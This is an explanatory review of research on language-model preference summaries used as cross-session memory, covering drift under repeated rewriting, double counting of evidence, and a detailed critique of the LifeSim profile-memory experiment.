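# Preference summaries as memory: can they keep a language model's picture of a user stable across sessions?

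## What a preference summary is and what stability means

A preference summary is a short text or structured record in which a language model notes what one user likes, dislikes and expects. Software stores the summary outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and adds it to the model's input when the same user returns. A session is one self-contained conversation or task, and a user's sessions in order form a trajectory. In *LifeSim*, Duan, Huang and Wei (2026) use the term "profile memory" for the loop in which a model writes or refines the summary after each session and reads it in the next. They found that its benefits were limited. The question is whether this loop keeps the model's picture of the user accurate over a long trajectory.

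Take an invented user, Nadia, who brings three unrelated errands to the same assistant.

| Session | What Nadia wants | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plan for a weekend in Lyon. She asks for a short list instead of paragraphs and turns down a flight, because she would rather take the train. | Likes short lists. Prefers trains to flying. |
| 2 | A letter to her landlord, in full sentences and without legal phrases. | Likes short lists for plans; letters in full sentences and plain words. Prefers trains to flying. |
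| 3 | A visit to her sister in Lisbon. A new job leaves her only two days, so she will fly. | Likes short lists for plans; letters in full sentences and plain words. Prefers trains, but flies when time is short. |

Session 1 starts with no stored summary. When Nadia opens session 2, the software pastes the first summary into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before her first message. The second summary replaces the first at the start of session 3, and the third will replace the second at the start of session 4.

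*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) implements a preference summary and publishes the prompts. After each session, the model receives its current notes and the whole transcript. It is instructed to identify what the user asked it to change, to refine, combine or split older notes where needed, and to keep everything useful without inventing anything. It returns a new set of notes, which goes into the next system prompt. At each turn during a session, a separate model call selects the notes relevant to the current request. After twenty sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), compared with 21,748 for the conversations. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) applies much the same idea to one long history. It splits the history into fixed-size chunks and has the model revise a single compact memory after each one.

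The loop fits in one line:

S<sub>t</sub> = W(S<sub>t−1</sub>, C<sub>t</sub>)

Here C<sub>t</sub> is the transcript of session t, S<sub>t</sub> is the summary written after it, and W is the model acting as writer. The model also acts as reader, answering in session t + 1 with S<sub>t</sub> in its context. The formula does not include earlier transcripts, so when the model writes the summary for session 10, its information about session 1 has passed through nine successive summaries.

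### Why the memory sits outside the model

A language model's weights don't change during ordinary use, so the model learns nothing lasting from a conversation. Within a session, it works from its context, the limited amount of text it can read at one time. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0* that longer contexts only postpone the problem, because months of conversation will still exceed them and a remark about food may be separated from the current message by hours of talk about programming.

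Models handled such buried remarks badly on PrefEval, a benchmark introduced by Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* It pairs 1,000 preferences with later requests and separates them with unrelated chats. The requests are chosen so that a model that forgets the preference is likely to violate it. For instance, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Even when the user had stated the preference outright, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five intervening turns, and most models scored under 10% after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens.

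Those models date from 2024 and their scores are outdated, but the pattern of failure is still instructive. On restaurant requests, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.14 with 300 turns between the preference and the request, and 0.98 when the prompt included one sentence reminding it to consider the user's preferences. The model could evidently retrieve the preference but usually did not without the reminder. At ten turns, the same reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.07 to 0.91, but at 300 turns the model scored only 0.05 even with the reminder, which looks more like a failure to find the preference. A summary could plausibly help with both problems, since it leaves little text to search and its place in the system prompt serves as a standing reminder.

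Later tests found the same decline. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on the histories of 100 synthetic users. Adherence to preferences fell as the context grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same length, it fell further when more of the filler came between the preference and the request. In *PERMA* (2026), the score of a model tuned for million-token contexts fell from 0.766 to 0.716 in a test that averaged 116,000 tokens. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may do better, so the size of the problem today is uncertain, but rereading a user's full history certainly still takes extra computation.

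Giving a model a longer list of a user's preferences may not help it predict what the user will choose. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of preferences and asked it to predict a choice that none of them stated. Its accuracy was 61.5% with five preferences of mixed character and 59.5% with 25. Each run had 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about three and a half points, so the drop could be chance, but the twenty extra preferences brought no gain. Accuracy was 99.25% when the five preferences shared the personality trait behind the question. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose the five using trait labels that no deployed assistant would have, and Gemini had also generated the questions.

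In PrefEval, mentioning further preferences on other topics made a model more faithful to the original one. This is compatible with the PACIFIC result, despite the apparent conflict, because PrefEval requests depend on a preference the user has already stated, whereas PACIFIC questions require the model to infer one from related preferences. Together, the results suggest that the choice of entries in a summary matters more than their number.

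### Other ways to remember a user

The simplest alternative to a summary is to put the full history in the context, so that no information is lost before the model reads it. When Chhikara and colleagues asked factual questions about conversations of some 26,000 tokens, the full history scored 72.9% and their own system 66.9%. The slowest answers took about 17 seconds with the full history and under 1.5 seconds with their system. Mehri and colleagues found that notes did better than the full history when a model worked through medical problems with a user. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 45.8% of sessions without memory, 44.1% with the full history and 50.0% with its notes. Recalling a fact is a different task from behaving as a user wishes, and this model often lost track of the conversation when it had the whole history to read.

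Retrieval memory stores many entries, often raw pieces of conversation that preserve the user's own words, and shows the model only those it ranks as most relevant to the current request. Its weakness is that it can miss useful entries. For example, a request for a restaurant may not resemble a remark made months earlier about trouble hearing in noisy rooms.

An extracted fact store such as Mem0 keeps short statements instead of raw text. After each exchange, a model extracts candidate facts, compares each with the ten most similar stored facts, and decides whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. Changing one fact therefore leaves the others intact, whereas a writer that composes a summary afresh can change any of them. The reader still depends on retrieval to see the right facts.

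In *A-MEM*, by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), a model stores each memory as a note with keywords, tags, a description and links to related notes. When a new note is added, the model may rewrite the descriptions and tags of existing notes related to it, so an old entry can change even if the user has not returned to the subject.

Per-user training changes a model's weights, or a small set of additional weights, using one person's data. The user has no text to read or correct, and the provider has to maintain separate weights for every user. When Zhao and colleagues introduced PrefEval, they set this approach aside because they considered a single adaptable chatbot more scalable.

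Compared with these, a preference summary has the advantage of fitting entirely into every prompt, so there is no search that could miss something. The drawback is that its writer must decide at the end of one session what will matter in later ones, without knowing what they will involve.

### Three senses of stability

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the central problem of dialogue memory as deciding what to retain, update or forget. "Stable" can therefore mean three things, and a memory may be stable in one sense but not the others.

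Constancy means that the picture stays the same while the user has not changed. If Nadia still likes short lists, the entry about lists remains and keeps its meaning. Accumulation means that the picture grows more accurate with more evidence. The usual measure is preference recovery, which is how well the model, or someone reading its memory, can reconstruct the user's true preferences, scored against a known answer. Responsiveness means that the picture changes when the user does.

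If the writer copied Nadia's first summary forward word for word after every session, constancy would be perfect. But accumulation would fail in session 2, because the file would never mention letters, and after session 3 the assistant would keep offering her trains for two-day trips. A writer that used only the latest conversation would be responsive enough to record after session 3 that Nadia flies, but it would have dropped the entries about lists and letters. A chart of preference recovery would show a flat line both for a memory that neither learns nor forgets and for one that gains one entry and loses another each session.

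Constancy and responsiveness conflict whenever the evidence is thin. One flight to Lisbon may mean that Nadia's taste has changed, or that she still prefers trains and this trip was an exception. Keeping the old entry can delay recognition of a real change, but overwriting it after one trip can erase a preference she still holds. The summary in the table avoids this choice by recording the condition, which is possible only because Nadia gave her reason. A simulation whose users have fixed preferences, as in LifeSim, can measure constancy and accumulation but not responsiveness.

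### Four stages at which a preference can go missing

Suppose that Nadia sleeps badly and needs a quiet hotel room. For this to influence a later answer, four things have to happen.

A user has to reveal a preference for the model to learn it, either by stating it directly or by implying it, for example by complaining about last month's hotel. Guo and colleagues compared four forms of expression, from a plain statement to feedback scattered over several sessions, and found that models followed implied preferences less well than stated ones.

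The summary writer has to record the preference. A complaint about one hotel can look like a detail of one trip, so a writer told to be concise may leave it out or note it too vaguely to be useful ("cares about hotels").

The software has to put a saved preference in the model's prompt. This happens automatically when every prompt includes the whole summary. It may fail with retrieval memory, or with any filter that selects only the notes that seem relevant.

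Finally, the model reading the summary has to apply the preference. A model can have "needs quiet rooms" in its context and still recommend a hotel above a nightclub. In PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues counted a related error, answers that acknowledged a preference and then went against it. This error appeared once reminders and retrieval had made the models aware of the preference. Zhao and colleagues also counted answers based on a preference the user never had.

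Neither Nadia nor an experimenter who scores only the final answer can tell which stage caused the bad recommendation. That matters because fixing how memory is written won't correct errors in how it is read. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) divides the system's work into writing, managing and reading, which leaves out the user's part, expressing preferences. A fair test should not count a preference that nobody has expressed as a memory failure.

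### Simulated users and judge models

Scoring preference recovery requires a list of the user's true preferences, and no such list exists for real people. Researchers therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays a user with assigned preferences. Mehri and colleagues give each simulated user a persona and three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as ending every reply with a one-line summary. If a reply breaks any of the three, the simulator objects and refuses to make progress on the task until the assistant complies. With 100 users, five sets of problems and twenty sessions on each set, every assistant goes through 10,000 sessions, far more than would be feasible with volunteers. The simulator is less realistic than a volunteer, however, because it may not be able to use a reply in the wrong format, whereas Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a real person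 often can.

A second model usually grades the replies. In PrefEval, a judge model answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a preference, and is helpful. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and found 5% of them wrong. Multiple-choice questions need no judge, but Guo and colleagues suspect that models can pick the odd one out among the options without knowing the preference.

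Judge models can also be biased towards their own output. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that read images, open models graded one another's conversations, and every model favoured its own, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also reports self-preference in medical conversations, with no consistent relation to conversation length. If this bias carries over to memory tests, it will distort rankings of different models more than changes in one model's scores between sessions. Duan and colleagues average the verdicts of three judge models, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias but not of an error that all three share.

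## How errors enter and persist when a summary is rewritten after every session

The loop S<sub>t</sub> = W(S<sub>t−1</sub>, C<sub>t</sub>) keeps no copy of what a rewrite drops. If Nadia's fourth summary leaves out her preference for trains, later rewrites can't restore it unless she shows the preference again, and she may not plan another trip for months.

In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) measured how this one-way loss affects recall. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document containing twelve facts and periodically replaced its working memory with a summary it had written. At the end it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it summarised most often. It recalled about 95% when it instead kept the text in an archive and retrieved the relevant part for each question. A model this small writes badly by present standards, so the size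 of the gap is a poor guide to current assistants, although a stronger model couldn't recover the discarded text either.

A lossy memory can still be far better than none. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent that rewrote its text memory answered 71% of questions spanning several sessions, while one that did no rewriting answered none. When the experimenters corrupted details during the rewrite, recall fell to between 67% and 45%, depending on the rate of corruption. The test used only three histories, but the difference between 71% and zero is hard to attribute to chance. Over many sessions, the outcome depends on how the gains from each rewrite compare with the losses.

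### A model of correction and corruption

A simple model shows how that balance works. It is an illustration only, and its numbers come from no experiment. A summary stores one yes-or-no preference, such as whether Nadia prefers trains. In each session, the writer corrects a wrong entry with probability p and corrupts a right one with probability q. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the entry is right after session t. There are two ways for it to be right after the next session: it was right and survived, or it was wrong and the writer corrected it. Adding the two probabilities gives

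a<sub>t+1</sub> = a<sub>t</sub>(1 − q) + (1 − a<sub>t</sub>)p

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions cancel out, that is, when (1 − a)p = aq. The long-run accuracy is therefore a* = p/(p + q). The gap between current accuracy and this limit shrinks by the factor 1 − p − q in every session, so

a<sub>t</sub> = a* + (1 − p − q)<sup>t</sup>(a<sub>0</sub> − a*)

The table follows two writers that use the same memory design and start at 60%.

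| | p | q | Start | Session 1 | Session 5 | Session 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| Second writer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 60% | 60% | 58% | 58% | 57% |

The first writer's line rises, while the second's is nearly flat and slopes slightly down. Duan and colleagues found lines of both kinds in LifeSim. Different error rates alone could explain such a contrast, although the model cannot show that they did. A rising line doesn't prove that a writer is good, because the second writer's line would also have risen, towards the same 57%, if it had started at 40%.

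Even at its limit of 80%, the first writer corrupts 4% of all entries in each session and corrects another 4%. Over ten sessions, it corrupts about 40% of the entries that were right at the start, though it later repairs many of them.

The correction rate also depends on the user. If Nadia discusses travel in one session out of ten, and the writer notices her preference half the time, p is 0.05. With q also at 0.05, the limit is 50%. If she never shows a preference again, p is zero, and about 60% of the entries that began right would still be right after ten sessions, and 36% after twenty. On this reasoning, a summary should be least reliable about the preferences that come up least often, which the user also has the fewest chances to correct.

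The model does not account for preferences that vary in strength or apply only under certain conditions, or for the different harms done by missing and wrong entries. It assumes that the user never changes and that both rates stay fixed, although a longer summary or an ambiguous session could alter them. It also treats each entry separately, but one bad rewrite can destroy many entries at once. Finally, it leaves out how the assistant uses the summary, so it cannot represent an assistant that ignores a correct entry.

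A pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gives some idea of how widely such rates vary. Twelve models each maintained a profile of a user over eight rounds, beginning with three facts. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed 0.4–5% of them from one round to the next, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70–82%. A removal may delete a right entry or a wrong one, so these figures are not estimates of p or q. Sun and colleagues saw no model withdraw an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile of a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

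The pilot had only two personas, and its prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes, which would itself keep removals low. The differences between models are more informative because all twelve had the same prompt. They suggest that some models hardly ever remove a wrong guess, while others replace most of the profile at every rewrite.

### Whether drift settles

The model above settles at a limit instead of deteriorating without end. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report something similar within single conversations. They compared the word-by-word predictions of a test model with those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for behaviour consistent with the user's goal. Their measure of drift, D, was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They describe its course from turn to turn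 as

D<sub>t+1</sub> = D<sub>t</sub> + g<sub>t</sub>(D<sub>t</sub>) + η<sub>t</sub> − δ<sub>t</sub>

Here g<sub>t</sub> is the systematic tendency of drift to grow or shrink at its current level, η<sub>t</sub> is bounded random noise, and δ<sub>t</sub> is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. They estimated g<sub>t</sub> by fitting a straight line, ΔD = c + bD, to the change in drift from one turn to the next. If b is negative, drift stops changing on average at −c/b. The correction and corruption model can be written in the same form, as Δa = p − (p + q)a.

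In the first experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit) while new instructions pushed them towards a chatty style and personal anecdotes. In the second, models played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations. Drift fluctuated in both experiments but did not keep climbing. In τ-bench, restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6–12%. It also raised a judge model's scores for alignment with the goal, from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

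The evidence that a force pulls drift back is weaker than the evidence that drift stayed within bounds. A slope of −1 means that drift at the next turn does not depend on drift at the present one, as would happen with random scatter around a fixed average. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, and an equation with that slope swings ever more widely around its equilibrium. Each fit also appears to rest on only seven changes between turns, too few to rule out a slow decline. Reminders did not always help, either. In the rewriting task, they raised the fitted equilibrium of Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. The reported divergences are also hard to reconcile, since the baseline average for Llama 3.1 8B is 5.8 in one place and 0.42 in another.

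The larger difficulty is applying the result to memory. Dongre and colleagues left the whole conversation in the model's context, so the model could reread the original instructions at every turn, whereas a model that rewrites a profile has only the last summary. Their reminders also restated a goal that the experimenters knew, but in ordinary use only the user can supply the correct information. The study gives reason to doubt that errors in a loop must grow without limit. However, it does not estimate where a repeatedly rewritten summary would settle, and a stable memory could still be too inaccurate to be useful.

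### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Work on repeated rewriting began with texts passed along chains of models, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, which drifted towards "attractors", values that depended on the model and its instructions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied distortion in chains of translation. Neither paper tested preference summaries, but repeated rewriting might similarly pull different users' summaries towards the phrasing the model favours.

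A summary can also lose information suddenly. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "context collapse" for a case on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks through applications such as email. The agent rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached without notes.

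This is one case, chosen to illustrate a danger, and a preference summary is already so short that a rewrite has less to remove. But the case shows that a single model call can remove almost everything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoid full rewrites by storing separate items and using ordinary code to merge small changes into them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested rewriting more systematically. They took 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, gave the model the correct solutions, and had it write down general lessons. When it drew the lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved every one. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The model received the same solutions in both conditions, so the drop must have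 come from how the memory was updated.

Newer models did better, but their accuracy still fell after an initial rise. Given full control over its own memory, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. GPT-5.5 went from 78% to 80% and then to 68%, below its score without memory. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also rose, then fell back to or below their starting points. Constant rates of correction and corruption like those in the table could not produce this pattern, because accuracy would move steadily towards its limit. In terms of those rates, corrections became rarer or corruptions more common as the memory grew. A test that stops after ten sessions could therefore show only the initial improvement.

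To find out which part of an update causes the harm, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted the inputs or actions available to GPT-5.4 while it updated its memory.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only added entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted entries but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
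| Kept raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

They conclude that rewriting entries in place is the most damaging single step, but their figures arguably suggest that showing the model its old entries does more harm. Forbidding edits gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries as well gained another 20. Seeing earlier lessons seems to have distorted how the model interpreted new evidence. This is worrying for profile memory, where the model always sees the old summary when it writes the new one.

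Preferences may survive rewriting better than puzzle-solving lessons do, though, because a lesson has to generalise to unseen cases and "prefers trains" mostly does not. The damage most likely to carry over to preferences is the loss of conditions, since many of the faulty lessons no longer stated when they applied. In Nadia's summary, "prefers trains, but flies when time is short" could shrink to "prefers trains". An assistant relying on that harmless-looking entry would give her the wrong advice for her next two-day trip.

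Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found this kind of change in memories of simulated users. Of 391 memories that models wrote from long conversations, 78 lacked support in the earlier conversation or contradicted it. One memory described a woman who aspired to found a sports academy as "actively building" it, and her generally supportive friends as supporters of the academy. Each part had some basis in the conversations, which makes such an error hard to spot. When a second model checked memories before storage, it still admitted 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the checking method.

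Errors became much more common over further rounds of rewriting. For Gemma, the share of memories with altered timing rose from 8.4% when first written to 69.7% by round four, and the share that confused plans, possibilities and facts rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. For Qwen, both shares ended above 90%. Liu and Zhao treat these trends as descriptive because the writer's settings and the set of memories also changed between rounds. The rise is too steep to dismiss, but it is unknown how much of it comes from rewriting alone.

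*DynamicMem* (2026) also followed simulated users over 15 months and found that five memory systems became steadily worse at reconstructing users' whole profiles, especially preferences the users had only implied. Because the users changed over time, some of the decline may have come from failing to update the profiles rather than losing detail.

### Counting one session many times

An entry can keep its wording through every rewrite while the model grows too confident in it. Suppose Nadia refuses a flight, which she is twice as likely to do if she prefers trains as if she does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of each new, independent piece of evidence, so even odds that she prefers trains become 2 to 1, or a 67% belief. Her next five sessions concern letters and recipes, so the odds should stay where they are. If the model instead treats the stored line "prefers trains"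 as fresh evidence of the same strength in each session, the odds double five times, to 2 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 64 to 1. Its belief rises to 98% on the evidence of one refused flight.

A summary that kept counts ("one session for, none against") would have stayed at 2 to 1. If Nadia then books a flight, and that is equally strong evidence in the other direction, the counts become one each and the belief returns to 50%. For the writer that counted the same session six times, the odds fall only from 64 to 1 to 32 to 1, a 97% belief, and it would take five more such bookings to reach even odds. Some newer memory designs store counts of this kind.

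In controlled tests, some models count repeated evidence as if it were new. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources made three reports each, and any single report was right 65% of the time. When a source's three reports were copies of one another, they should have counted as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9. When the reports overlapped only in part, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a fraction of a percent of the exact weights.

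Telling a model to count each source once is a risky remedy. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. It also made Opus and Sol less accurate on independent reports, which they had weighed correctly without it. In a preference summary, this rule would treat a user who refused flights on five separate trips like one who refused once.

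The prompts used by Shao and colleagues labelled the source of every report and stated how closely the reports depended on one another. An ordinary preference summary omits this information. The entry "Prefers trains" looks the same whether one session supports it or six, so even a model that reasons perfectly about evidence would have to guess how well supported it is.

Rewording can make copies of a claim harder to discount. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Pro accepted a claim in 76% of cases when it read three identical news reports, and in every case when the three were worded differently. A note explaining that the reports were reprints of one story helped some models but made no significant difference to others. Something similar could happen when a summary is repeatedly rewritten. If the old summary includes Nadia's preference for trains and the assistant mentions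 it in a reply, the summary writer then finds the same preference in two places, worded differently.

The assistant's own behaviour can make a stored preference look better supported than it is. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes "self-reinforcing error", in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and produces observations that seem to confirm it. In its example, an agent records a temporarily unavailable service as having failed and avoids it in later sessions. Similarly, an assistant that offers Nadia only trains will see her book only trains. Counting the sessions that support a preference would not solve this, because each booking would be counted as support. The record would also have to show whether she chose the train herself or accepted the only option offered.

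Repeated weak evidence can also wear down a correct entry. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) works this out for a user whose preference stays the same. Let M be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true preference over some rival. After T updates,

M<sub>T</sub> = M<sub>0</sub> + Σ g<sub>t</sub>X<sub>t</sub>

where X<sub>t</sub> is the support that update t appears to give the true preference and g<sub>t</sub> is the weight that the memory places on it. A memory that accepts everything has g<sub>t</sub> = 1 throughout. If misleading evidence arrives with probability ρ and costs γ on average, the expected value of M falls by at least ργ per update, provided that nothing in the other updates restores it. Suppose that one session in four misleads the writer and halves the odds. A correct belief held at 8 to 1 would then be down to even odds after about twelve sessions.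 Setting g<sub>t</sub> to zero would prevent the erosion, at the cost of all responsiveness.

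## The LifeSim experiment: summaries and preference recovery over ten scenarios

Most of the rewriting experiments described above used documents, puzzles or isolated facts. Duan and colleagues tested profile memory itself with LifeSim, which simulates users who bring an assistant a series of everyday requests. They posted the study in March 2026, and it appeared that July in a volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their test, LifeSim-Eval, has 120 simulated users with ten events each, for a total of 1,200 sessions, which the paper calls scenarios.

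### How LifeSim builds a user and a life

A LifeSim user has a profile in three parts. The first covers demographics such as age, income and religion. The second describes personality using the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits in psychology. The third holds long-term preferences, which stay the same in every session. Most are broader than Nadia's liking for trains and concern, for example, how much the user values autonomy or wants emotional support. Duan and colleagues took the demographics from a dataset of Twitter users and the preferences from AlignX, a set of 90 personality and preference dimensions based on psychological theories of human needs. Besides the personality traits, they kept 40 dimensions that matter in daily life.

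One published profile describes a young man who has high standards for his surroundings, wants structured and detailed communication, avoids confrontation, insists on making his own decisions and likes stable routines.

The simulator gives each user ten events, each leading to a request for the assistant. It starts from a year of real check-ins in New York and Tokyo on Foursquare, an app on which people record the places they visit, and matches each user with the movements of someone whose apparent profile is similar. At each stop, the chance of an event rises with the time since the last event. When an event occurs, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 generates three plausible events for that user, place and time: one physical, one psychological and one caused by the surroundings. For each of these, the simulator retrieves three candidates from a pool of about 113,000 pairs of events and requests, in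 which the requests originate in real people's conversations with chatbots.

The model ranks the nine candidates by plausibility and removes any that are impossible. The software then draws one at random, choosing candidate i with probability

P(I<sub>i</sub>) = e<sup>−r<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>−r<sub>k</sub></sup>

where r<sub>i</sub> is the candidate's rank. If all nine remain, the most plausible wins about 63% of the time and the second about 23%, so a simulated life does not always take the most obvious course. Finally, the model adapts the event and the request to the user and the setting.

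Borrowing requests from real people probably makes the simulated lives more varied. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe LifeSim as the closest earlier work to their own simulator of everyday life. They found that a language model inventing a person's actions kept repeating the same routines, even when asked for realistic and diverse behaviour.

Qwen3-32B plays every user in the conversations. Its instructions are to reflect all the preferences in the profile, object mildly when the assistant goes against one, and avoid revealing personal information or mentioning the event directly. The assistant therefore learns about most preferences from the user's tone and objections, seldom from a plain statement.

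Three human annotators rated 30 of these conversations and gave Qwen3-32B's users 95.3 out of 100 for consistency with their profiles. This is good evidence that the simulator stays in character, but the ratings don't measure whether a reader could infer the profile from the conversation. The young man above asks for a single tool to vet, score and schedule training partners, and complains that existing platforms don't leave him in full control. An attentive reader could infer that he likes structure and autonomy. But little in the published conversation points to his high standards for his surroundings, so an assistant could miss this preference without reasoning badly.

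In another published example, the profile describes a young woman who likes solitude and has little interest in supporting other people, but the events beneath it happen to a middle-aged married man who wants to send encouraging messages to his fitness group. This may just be an editing mistake. A judge model gave LifeSim's event sequences 97.0 out of 100 for agreement with the profiles, which suggests that such mismatches are rare. Where they do occur, even a perfect summary writer would infer the wrong preferences from the conversation.

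### What the score measures

In the memory experiment, the model under test writes or refines its own preference summary after each session and reads it in later ones. For each session, it also labels every preference dimension "high" or "low", for instance a high need for autonomy. Preference recovery is the share of labels that match the profile:

A = (number of correct labels) / D

where D is the number of dimensions. A model that labels three of five dimensions correctly scores 60%. The software compares the labels directly, so the biases of judge models don't enter into this score.

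Because there are only two labels, blind guessing scores 50% on average. In single sessions without any history, the fourteen models that Duan and colleagues tested scored between 57.1% (gpt-oss-20B) and 65.0% (DeepSeek-V3.2). Suppose that a model knows a share k of the labels and guesses the others. It gets half of its guesses right, so its expected score is

A = k + (1 − k)/2, and therefore k = 2A − 1

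By this measure, the weakest model performed as well as if it had been given the correct labels for 14% of the items and guessed the rest by coin toss, and the best as if it had been given 30%.

Even these figures may overstate how well the models recover preferences. Duan and colleagues do not report how many users are "high" on each dimension. If the more common label on each dimension applied to 62% of users, a program that always gave that label would score 62% without reading anything, and would beat twelve of the fourteen models.

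A rise in score over a user's ten sessions is better evidence of learning, since the true labels stay the same throughout. However, the score could also rise because repeated rewriting pulls the summary towards the model's favoured phrasing. Suppose a model gradually starts describing everyone as wanting structure and autonomy. If most users do want them, its score will rise even though it has learned nothing about any particular person. Scoring each summary against a different user's profile as well would expose this, because a summary that captured the individual should score clearly worse on the wrong profile. Duan and colleagues report no such control.

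The scores are also surprisingly close together. Only 7.9 points separate the best model from the worst, whereas the same models ranged from 35.8% to 59.3% in recognising intentions that the user had not stated. GPT-5 recovered 60.3% of preferences and the much smaller Gemma3-12B recovered 60.7%. The conversations themselves may limit the scores, since a session about changing a baby's nappy can reveal only so much about the parent. If so, a summary would be useful, because different sessions will reveal different preferences. It would also mean that nobody knows what a good score is. Human readers labelling the same transcripts would have provided a benchmark.

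### Which models gained

Duan and colleagues report that adding the memory brought "consistent benefits". They graph preference recovery over the ten sessions and fit a straight line to each model's scores, but do not state the slopes or the size of the gain. Scores rose clearly for Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, but stayed nearly flat or declined slightly for Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-27B. In the appendix, they report similar trends for further models, except for Qwen3-32B and Llama3.1-8B. They do not say how these two differed, but they attribute the behaviour to wrong predictions carried forward, which implies that the scores stayed flat or fell.

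The table shows these outcomes alongside three results from the single-session tests. The column for rigid replies gives the share of replies in which a judge model found that the assistant failed to adapt to what the user had just said.

| Model | Preference recovery | Unstated intentions recognised | Rigid replies | Course with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.7% | 35.8% | 62.7% | Clear rise |
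| Gemma3-27B | 61.8% | 44.2% | 40.1% | Flat or slightly down |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 44.4% | 61.8% | Flat or slightly down |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.8% | 46.3% | 52.6% | Clear rise |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.7% | 51.2% | 42.1% | Exception, apparently no gain |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.5% | 40.3% | 64.2% | Exception, apparently no gain |

Gemma and Qwen each have a model that gained and a model that did not, so model family does not explain the difference. Size does not explain it either, since the gains came from the smaller Gemma model and the middle-sized Qwen model. The two clear successes have 12 and 14 billion parameters, but this is probably a coincidence, given how few models there are and that there is no obvious reason why that size should suit the task.

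Duan and colleagues write in the introduction that simple profile memory offers "limited benefits", but in the results they call the benefits "consistent". Both descriptions can be true if memory helped most models a little, or helped them without producing steady improvement. But "consistent" cannot mean that every model kept improving, given the flat lines and the exceptions in the appendix.

A model with memory has no summary in the first session, so it should start level with the same model without memory. If its accuracy then follows a nearly flat line, memory could still have helped in different ways. The first summary may have raised accuracy, with no further gains from later ones. Suppose that a model scores 60% in session 1, rises to 64% with its first summary and stays there. A straight line fitted to these ten scores rises by only two points from beginning to end, which most readers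 would call nearly flat. Alternatively, accuracy without memory may have fallen in later sessions while the summary held the model's accuracy steady. A fitted line does not distinguish these cases. It can even be perfectly flat when accuracy climbs for five sessions and falls back over the next five, which is roughly the pattern that some newer models showed when they repeatedly rewrote lessons from puzzles.

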